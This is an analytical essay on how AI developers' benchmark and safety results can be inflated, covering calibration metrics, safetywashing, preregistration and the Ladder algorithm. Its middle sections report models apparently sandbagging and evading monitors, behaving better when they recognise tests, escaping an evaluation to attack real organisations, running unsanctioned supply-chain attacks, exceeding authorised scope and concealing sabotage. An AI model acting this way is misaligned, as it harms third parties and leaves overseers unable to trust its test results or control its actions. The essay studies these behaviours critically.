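Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. Consider only the answer the model picks, and let c be its confidence and a the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

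Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Only the first part measures calibration. The second depends on accuracy and shrinks as the model gets closer to answering everything correctly.

Suppose model A is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Model B is always 80% sure but is right 90% of the time, so its confidence is off by 10 points. Its Brier score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.10. Model B has a much better (lower) Brier score despite its worse calibration, so a developer could replace A with B and announce an improvement in calibration.

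The same thing happens with real models. Across the chat models, good Brier scores on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration part of the score (the square root of the average of (a − c)²), the correlation fell to 20.1%. For image-recognition models, the correlation fell from 98.5% to 15.2%. Calibration error was more strongly correlated with accuracy on other language tests. On PIQA, which tests practical common sense, the correlation was 47.9%, above the paper's 40% limit for a low correlation.

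The Brier score is useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's accuracy changes little between them. It is misleading for comparing different models, as in a launch table.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

With 26 models, a correlation of 62% has a 95% interval from about 30% to 82%. For Chatbot Arena the true interval is wider, because some of the 26 models were not on the leaderboard. The models also came from only eight developers, and eight of the models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Related models share training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 26 models provided only as much evidence as 13 independent ones, Arena's interval would run from 9% to 88%. The interval for ETHICS would still start at 48%, so the finding for the most strongly correlated tests is fairly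 reliable.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correlations measured on a small group of models can easily mislead. Across 18 models, the ability to recognise harmless behaviour by AI agents had a correlation of only 0.02 with refusing or failing to complete harmful tasks. In the first seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

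A shared format can also make two tests rank models alike. In eight of Ren and colleagues' 12 capability tests, the model chooses among given answers, as it does in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. When models instead wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA and a judge model rated only whether they were true, the correlation with capability fell from 81.2% to 32.8%. But a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. When the score also required informative answers, the correlation was 72.9%. Format can't be the whole explanation, since models also write their own answers on MT-Bench, which had a correlation of 78.7%.

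*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how format affects benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same quality. The biggest difference was between tests in which a language model grades free-form answers and all the others. Some of the gap between jailbreak tests and knowledge tests in Ren and colleagues' table may therefore come from how researchers score them.

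Another objection is that a rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are. If the weakest model scores 90.0% on a safety test, the strongest scores 90.5%, and the rest fall between them in order of capability, the correlation is 100%, but the half-point gain is too small for a developer to advertise. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much scores vary between models as well as the correlation. In reply, adamk agreed that this was a more natural way to describe the risk and said that the authors had focused on correlations to have one standard measure.

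### Whether capability causes safety

A high correlation does not show that capability produces the safety score. Another LessWrong user, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety methods to apply. Real safety work could therefore produce the correlation. The user also noted that someone could lower a test's correlation by including more models with special safety training. Here adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, and described them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

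A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the models were trained. When Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis on 27 base models, which have had no chat training, resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation of −79.2% with capability, compared with −31.4% in chat models. They report that the results did not change markedly, which is true of ETHICS (70.3%), GPQA (80.4%) and sycophancy (−65.6%) but not of jailbreak resistance. A likely reason is that a capable base model is better at carrying out a harmful request, and later training teaches many chat models to refuse. Because the correlation depends on the models as well as the test, evaluators have to measure it again when training methods change. In the LessWrong discussion, adamk suggested comparing only models that had received similar training.

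Greater capability probably does make models safer in some ways. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, which benefits patients whether or not the developer was aiming for safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models may cause fewer accidents, but they argue that problems which disappear as models improve don't need special safety research. They add that the same improvement increases the harm a malicious user can do, as the WMDP results suggest.

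A higher TruthfulQA score can be good evidence that a model will repeat fewer falsehoods, but poor evidence that its developer has put effort into safety or that the model is less dangerous overall. The developer is safetywashing only if it uses the score to support either of the last two claims.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good, as Ren and colleagues also say. A test that gave random scores would have no correlation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data to check whether the tests with low correlations agreed with one another. Three jailbreak tests did, but most of the others did not. Those others may measure separate kinds of safety, or some may measure very little, and their low correlation with capability doesn't show which.

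### Newer models and tests

Ren and colleagues expected some of their correlations to change, and the models in their table are now more than two years old. They noted that TruthfulQA scores had correlated less closely with capability among weaker models, and predicted that sycophancy might also become more closely correlated with capability as models improved.

Desai and colleagues come closest to a replication. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same trait. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

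They also analyzed answers to individual questions. For each pair of tests, they compared two statistical models, one with a single ability per AI model across both tests and one with a separate ability for each test. If the tests measure different things, separate abilities should predict the answers better. For pairs of one ethics test and one capability test, separate abilities improved a standard measure of prediction accuracy by 0.012, the same as for pairs of capability tests. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired refusal tests with over-refusal tests, which measure whether an AI model turns down harmless requests. AI models that did well on one of these two kinds of test tended to do badly on the other.

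Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ ranks models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. They also found that this score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. A developer that reports only BBQ accuracy may therefore tell readers little about bias.

Wang and colleagues studied newer kinds of safety test. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and began with models released in 2024 and 2025. The first test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and the second used jailbreak prompts to seek harmful answers.

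| Safety measure | Correlation with capability, original 21 models | After adding about 20 more |
|---|---|---|
| Not blackmailing or leaking | −44% | −16% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 8% | 34% |

Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, and the researchers describe their work as exploratory. Still, none of the four figures is close to the roughly 80% that Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS and TruthfulQA. *PropensityBench* also reports only a weak correlation, about 10%, between its safety score and capability as measured by Arena ratings. Tests of a model's tendencies thus seem less open to safetywashing than tests of its knowledge. Ren and colleagues noticed the same pattern in 2024, but they warned against relying on the distinction without measuring each test.

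The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of test. In R-Judge, a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each agent behaved safely. The average of models' accuracies on safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with their MMLU scores, compared with 16% for accuracy on safe records alone. A developer that knew this could pick whichever metric favoured its new model.

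### Reporting safety at equal capability

A developer that wants to claim safety progress should show that its model is safer than other models of similar capability. It can do this by estimating how safety scores usually rise with capability and reporting how far its own model's score falls above or below that trend.

Suppose a developer's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 72. The new model is two units higher on a capability scale, and among other companies' models, each additional unit is associated with 4 more points on the test. We would therefore expect a score of 68 from capability alone, so only 4 of the 12 points gained are evidence of anything besides greater capability. If equally capable models typically differ by 5 points, those 4 points are weak evidence.

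This comparison is useful only if models of similar capability differ in safety, and they do. Among the more capable models Wang and colleagues tested, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%, and jailbreak resistance scores ranged from 45% to 99%. Safety still differed between developers after the researchers adjusted for capability, but they had too few models per company to say why.

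A developer can get clearer evidence of a safety method's effect by testing one model with and without it, since this largely holds capability fixed. Outsiders usually can't repeat this comparison because they don't have the version without the method. Ren and colleagues also doubt that a rule requiring this comparison would last, because researchers have abandoned similar rules before. They prefer measures designed to control for capability, such as calibration error, and recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability.

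A safety score should also count both kinds of mistake. R-Judge's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour. A program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested. A developer can also raise a refusal score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, so it should publish the model's over-refusal score alongside the refusal score.

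Adjusting for capability has drawbacks. If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety work, the adjustment will remove some of the effect of that work from the scores. The result also depends on the measure of capability. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and scientific reasoning, so adjusting for them doesn't remove differences in models' skill with tools. And a hospital choosing a model cares about how often the model gives dangerous advice, whatever the reason. Developers should therefore publish the unadjusted score for people deciding whether to use the model, and the adjusted one to support any claim that their safety work made a difference.

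## Developers' reports on the safety of their own models

A developer wants its model to score high on capability tests but low on many safety tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, for instance in biology or hacking. A misbehaviour test measures how often a model does things it shouldn't, such as deceiving its user or attacking systems outside its task. A high score on either can force the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay a launch.

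In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous models. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the company also accepted a 20% computing overhead for its new safety monitoring.

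Developers have less incentive to report low scores for hacking than for most other dangers, because many customers want a model that can find security flaws. No company would advertise a high rate of misbehaviour, but OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in the same launch post that advertised the model's perfect score on ExploitBench.

### How weak elicitation makes a model look safe

A company's rules might require extra safeguards if a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. If the model solves 60% with a good scaffold and plenty of time, but 40% with a poor scaffold and little time, the company can test it the second way, truthfully report 40%, and avoid the safeguards. If the same setup lowered the model's score by 20 points in a launch table, the company would look for the fault and fix it, but it has a reason to stop looking when the test is for dangerous capabilities.

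Refusals can also make a model seem less dangerous than it is. A model that declines to answer questions about toxins will score low even if it knows the answers, and someone who gets past the refusals can use that knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable AI agents appear. In its Zero Energy test, models try to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but its median successful run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

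Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards even these results as a minimum and thinks better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve them. However, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A test of dangerous capabilities can therefore understate a model's ability and still overstate its chances of success against a real company.

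Attackers can also try many times. By the reasoning behind pass@k, a safeguard that stops 99% of independent attacks has an 86% chance of stopping 15 in a row but only a 37% chance of stopping 100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. By the same formula, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also published a more demanding measure from the security company Gray Swan, which estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

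None of these examples shows that a developer weakened a danger test on purpose. OpenAI tested Astra with the safeguards switched off and reported that the model could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected browsers. But developers can under-elicit a model's abilities without intending to, because a busy team that gets a reassuring result has little reason to spend another month looking for dangerous abilities.

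### What the developer tests and counts

A developer can report only the misbehaviour it tests for. After its agents coordinated with one another, OpenAI wrote new tests for unrequested contact between agents. It discloses in the system card that none of these tests covers agents working for the same user in the same coding harness, although it had noticed such agents communicating in internal testing. Readers therefore know that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

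A test built from existing models' failures favours a new model, so it can exaggerate progress from one model to the next. The filter in Humanity's Last Exam may have had this effect. OpenAI built its main tests of harmful conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its fixed jailbreak tests from prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. It warns that the older models' low jailbreak scores are expected for this reason.

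As with Astra's ExploitBench score, a test without safeguards measures the underlying model, not the product customers get. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra with and without instructions about when to seek the user's approval, using simulated office tasks that encouraged mistakes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks. Without the instructions, Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, a reduction of 82%. With the instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a reduction of 63%.

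Developers also decide where to draw the line between minor and serious results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol and had a monitor rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra got 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol got 73, so OpenAI could report that serious flags fell by about half. That difference is too large to be chance, but flags at levels 1 and 2 fell by only 30%, and Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

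The threshold for the Critical rating leaves even more to judgement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model that meets it can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI wrote that definition and decides how many systems count as "many".

Finally, the developer chooses which version of a model is tested. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. If a developer keeps training its model after the test, the results may no longer apply to the version it releases.

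### Models that recognise tests

A misbehaviour test is meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. It fails if the model notices that it is in a test and behaves better than usual. Let a be the share of test runs that the model recognises, t its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r its rate when it believes the situation is real. Then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

Suppose two models misbehave 10% of the time when they believe the situation is real and never when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one recognises 60%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8% and 4%. The developer could announce that misbehaviour had halved, even though the only difference is that the newer model recognises more tests.

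To find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers read its written reasoning, the text it produces before it acts. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified research data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was short.

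OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks provides some evidence against this explanation for Astra's improvement. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this excludes only the tasks in which a model wrote that it was being tested. OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling its written reasoning, so it may have recognized other tests without mentioning them.

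A model that recognizes a test can also lower its capability score by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors designed to catch it. In November the company reported a case without such instructions. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) says that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is less reassuring if the developer can't check that the model was trying.

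### Training on situations like the test

A developer can honestly lower a model's misbehaviour rate by training it to behave better. But a model trained on test-like situations may learn to behave well only in those. Suppose a model goes outside its task in 40% of tempting situations, and training cuts this to zero in hacking exercises but only to 30% elsewhere. A developer that then tests the model on a new hacking exercise will measure a rate of zero and miss the misbehaviour in other situations.

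Developers can reduce the problem by using tests that differ from the training. OpenAI wrote some of Astra's misbehaviour tests after training ended. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. These precautions stop a model from learning the particular test, but a new test can still resemble the training in ways that real use doesn't.

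OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like contaminated tests.

### Two tests of whether Astra stays within its task

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether models stay within their assigned task. The test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of text from an authorised target. OpenAI also hid a copy of the text in a separate decoy service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol targeted the decoy in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI cited this result in the introduction to its launch post as evidence that Astra was its "most aligned model".

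AISI tested the same two models before Astra's release and got the opposite ranking. Its test simulated a difficult hacking evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that others rely on) on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

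| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden target | A decoy inside the test's own infrastructure | Software projects outside the test |
| Environment | Real exercises with a planted decoy | Entirely simulated by language models |
| What counted | A substantial attack on the decoy | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Hacking safeguards | Off | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |

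AISI's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, it would have needed at least 48 runs of each to get both percentages. Even with only 48, the gap would be about three standard errors, assuming the runs were independent. OpenAI's result of zero also has a margin of error. If nothing happens in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 300 clean runs would be compatible with a rate of 1%.

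OpenAI counted attacks on the decoy, while AISI's figures count completed attacks, which take more skill. If both models attempted a supply-chain attack in 40% of runs, and Astra completed 73% of its attempts and Sol 16%, the results would be almost exactly those AISI found, even though the models were equally willing to attack. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than Sol. If that is right, the difference in skill can't be the whole explanation.

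Astra carried out far fewer such attacks when the instructions were clearer. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier AISI count of 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and 2 in 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Real users, however, often give vague instructions. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the set-up or on what AISI counted.

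In AISI's test, Astra was in some ways more careful than Sol, often asking for permission before acting, which Sol never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, where a real user might have refused. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI considers test recognition the main limitation of its result, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when that suspicion is correct, 29.2% overstates how often it would attack in real use. But similar attacks have happened outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during its own testing in July. OpenAI says that Sol took two unsanctioned actions in those tests, where AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use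 the internet. In earlier incidents, some models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

If Astra avoided the decoy because it suspected a trap, that could bias OpenAI's result the other way. OpenAI's monitor found that when Astra reasoned about the test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about the decoy but attacked in about half the cases, so recognising a trap does not always stop a model from attacking.

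The two results are compatible, since a model can respect one kind of boundary and cross another. They show that OpenAI's 0% is poor evidence for a general claim that Astra stays within its task. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that the result offers limited evidence about other tasks. The two results don't show that OpenAI rigged its test, or which model is safer overall.

### Missing and late safety documents

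A developer can avoid unfavourable attention by publishing its safety results late or not at all. Two releases in spring 2025 led to disputes over late or missing safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing the release as experimental and saying that a model card, its name for a short safety document, would follow when the model became generally available. It published the card about three weeks later, and critics complained that the first version gave few details of tests for dangerous capabilities. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent document. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get one.

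In 2023, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but only those more powerful than any then available. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, since it released a stronger model, o3, with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. It is less convincing for tests of misbehaviour, because a weaker model can still deceive its users. Google's explanation is harder to accept because the public was already using the model, whatever the company called the release.

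In 2026 OpenAI published its Astra system card on launch day, and Anthropic has continued to publish a system card with each release. Some important information still came later. In its launch-day *Safety overview*, OpenAI said that Astra was better aligned than Sol but didn't mention that Astra often recognised when it was being tested. Six days later the company expanded the system card's discussion of this problem and added that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. AISI published its account of the supply-chain tests 25 days after the launch, although OpenAI's system card contains a summary.

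Outside test results can come late through no fault of the developer. AISI released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. By then, many customers had presumably decided whether to use the model.

### Bad news that developers have published

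Developers report some bad safety results despite their incentive to report only good ones. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious hacking rating, which brought burdens and controls. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The Next Web credits the company for disclosing this in its launch material.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a launch planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. OpenAI could have adjusted its tests until the model passed,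 but it apparently acted on the results.

Anthropic has also published unfavourable findings. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and sometimes acted without permission when operating a computer. It also disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software that tested it, which could let a misaligned model influence its own results. In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company blamed the break-ins on a misconfigured test environment.

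These disclosures show that developers publish some bad news, but not that they publish all of it. Suppose one company has four worrying findings and publishes them all, while another has twelve and publishes four. Their system cards would look equally frank, and the second company's admissions might make readers trust its good results more. As in Milgrom's example of the salesman, readers can penalise a company for withholding information only if they know the information exists.

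OpenAI's disclosure of the decline in monitorability is better evidence of candour than its disclosure of AISI's findings or the Critical rating. Outsiders would have struggled to discover the decline, and reporting it does not help sell the model. OpenAI had little to gain by withholding AISI's findings, since AISI could publish them itself, and the Critical rating also made Astra look capable.

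A company may also have nothing to report because it hasn't looked. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company found it only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's incident. The GPT-6.1 case points to another gap, which is that developers normally write system cards for models they release, so the public may never see the bad results that led a developer to shelve a model.

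## Reporting rules that limit inflation

Most of the inflation described so far depends on choices that developers make after seeing their results. Reporting rules either remove those choices or require developers to disclose them. Each rule below blocks a particular practice, but a determined developer can evade it.

| Rule | Practice it blocks | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of tests before anyone knows the results | Leaving out tests that went badly | Run the tests privately, then list the good ones |
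| Publish every version submitted to a leaderboard | Keeping only the luckiest of many scores | Pick the winner in-house before submitting |
| Use one released model for all rows | Using a different version for each benchmark | Change the settings instead of the model |
| Put a standard harness figure beside any custom one, with costs | Comparing a custom score with rivals' standard ones | Train the model to suit the standard harness |
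| Give error bars | Presenting noise as a lead | Count only some sources of error |
| State who funded the test and who can see it | Hiding ties to the test's makers | Disclose the money but not the access |
| Publish each safety test's capability correlation | Safetywashing | Choose comparison models that lower the correlation |

### Fixing the list of tests in advance

Under this rule, known as preregistration, a developer would publish a dated list of tests and settings before running any of them, and then publish every result. Some researchers already do something similar. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library cataloguing, used four versions of its task to test whether it ranked models in the same order as tests on real collections. Before running three of the versions, the researchers defined success as a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a confidence interval entirely above zero,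 in at least three of the four. They also disclosed that they already knew the result for the fourth.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes at companies. Its plan included a comparison with Arena's rankings only if Arena listed every model. One model was missing, but the researchers published the comparison anyway and told readers that it was not part of the plan.

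These examples depend on the researchers' honesty about what they knew and when. A developer can run a hundred benchmarks in private and then "preregister" the eight on which its model did best. This would be harder if an outside body chose the benchmarks, or if the developer had to publish its list before training ended, though it could still choose the list by testing earlier snapshots of the model.

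### Evidence from medical trials

The best evidence that registration works comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers registered none of the earlier trials before publishing the results, but registered all of the later ones. Registering a trial required them to declare its primary outcome, the main result for judging the treatment.

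| | Published before 2000, not registered | Published in 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials with a positive result fell from 57% to 8%. These figures match the paper's lists of individual trials, and recalculating the significance test gives the published value (χ² = 12.2, p = 0.0005).

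The registered trials also provide some evidence of how registration could have caused the fall. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, the researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and the share of positive trials would then have been close to the earlier 57%. A developer does much the same when it runs 20 benchmarks and features the best eight in its launch post.

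However, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes, and the institute became more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out the explanation that later trials compared treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, because the share using placebos hardly changed. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the fall.

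The comparison has two further problems. First, roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a physical measurement, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can usually change a measurement more easily than it can prevent deaths or heart attacks. This difference doesn't explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted deaths or other clinical events, positive results still dropped from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Second, 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so the researchers must have registered them partway through.

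The size of the fall is also uncertain. With only 25 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the later share runs from about 1% to 26%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed a wider set of very large trials and found that 33 of 120 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Registration probably reduced selective reporting in medicine, but it may work less well for AI benchmarks. A developer can run many benchmarks overnight without anyone outside the company knowing, then register them afterwards. It would be very hard to do the same with a trial involving thousands of patients.

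### Publishing every version

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version a developer submits, with no option to withdraw it. They also propose a public limit on private testing, such as three versions per developer at a time. If all versions are equally good, the best score among three is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.00 among 27, the number Meta tested. With 3,000 votes per version, luck would add about 5 points under this limit, down from about 13.

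Limiting developers to three versions at a time would not be enough alone, because they could test one set of three after another. Publishing all the scores would solve this, since readers who can see 27 scores know to discount the highest. But rivals would also learn how a developer's unreleased models perform, so developers might stop submitting them and recruit their own voters instead. They would then have to pay for the votes, but readers would again be unable to see that a developer had picked its best score from many.

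Requiring developers to use the same model for every row of a results table would prevent the practice LeCun described at Meta, where the team used different models for different benchmarks. The rule should also cover settings, because OpenAI's tables report a model's highest score at any reasoning effort. A developer could comply by naming the exact version and setting that customers can buy.

### The Ladder algorithm

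Repeated submissions can also inflate scores on tests with hidden answers, because each published score reveals something about those answers. Suppose someone submits many sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set scores about 50%. They keep the sets that scored slightly above 50% and, for each question, choose the answer most of those sets gave. Each set they kept is right slightly more often than it is wrong, so the combined answers are right more often still. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation in which this attack raised a score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

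*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) simulated the attack with 4,000 scored questions and showed that the gain was entirely false, because the final answers were no better than guesses on 8,000 other questions. A developer that keeps every change that raises its leaderboard score is carrying out a milder version of this attack, perhaps without realising it.

Blum and Hardt's solution is to reveal less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows when higher scores are better:

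1. The organiser measures the new submission's score but doesn't publish it.
2. The organiser compares it with the score currently on display for that team.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, the organiser displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise the display stays the same.

With a step of 1 point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured score | Score on display |
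|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 5 | 71.9 | 71 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 72 |

The Ladder shows the team only that neither its second nor its third submission beat 70 by more than a point. An ordinary leaderboard would also have shown that the second beat the third by 1.4 points. Because each rise in the Ladder's displayed score is at least 1 point, the score can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions the team makes, so the team can learn little about the hidden answers.

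Blum and Hardt proved a limit on the error, meaning the gap between the displayed score and the true score of the team's best submission so far. For n questions and k submissions, and with a suitably chosen step, the error is very likely to be at most

constant × ( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack described above can cause an error that grows with √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions can therefore make that error ten times larger, but they barely change the Ladder's limit. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if the team fixes all its submissions in advance, because choosing the best of k scores always involves some luck.

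The Ladder needs many questions because its error shrinks only with the cube root of their number, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Zheng's rule of thumb is that a test needs 1,000 questions for a step of 10 points and a million for a step of 1 point. By that rule, GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, would need a step of about 17 points, far too coarse to separate today's best models. Even these numbers are optimistic, because Zheng's full formula requires about 25,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error stays within 10 points after 1,000 submissions.

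Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on the competition website Kaggle. It produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's own system. Because that contest had little overfitting, the experiment shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack alone. Zheng later found a way to cheat the self-adjusting version by starting with answers that were half ones and half zeros and swapping one pair at a time.

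A team with several accounts can also defeat the Ladder, because each account gets its own feedback. Under Zheng's formula, ten accounts raise the number of questions needed from 25,000 to about 220,000. A developer that already has the questions and answers can bypass the Ladder entirely by measuring its own score as often as it likes. The Ladder is useful for contests with hidden answers and many submissions, but it doesn't address contaminated training data, custom harnesses or missing tests.

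### Harnesses, costs and error bars

If developers reported a standard score with every custom one, OpenAI's readers would have seen Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 next to its 99.9%. Reporting costs would also show whether a higher score came from more computing or from better software. In this case it was better software, since TNW reports that on the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the runs with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

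Error bars help readers ignore small leads, but developers can make them too narrow. The usual formula covers only chance variation in which questions a test contains. Messing also measured the effects of the prompt and of the language model judging the answers. In his studies of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. At those rates, a published standard error of 1 point should have been 2.1 to 3.3 points.

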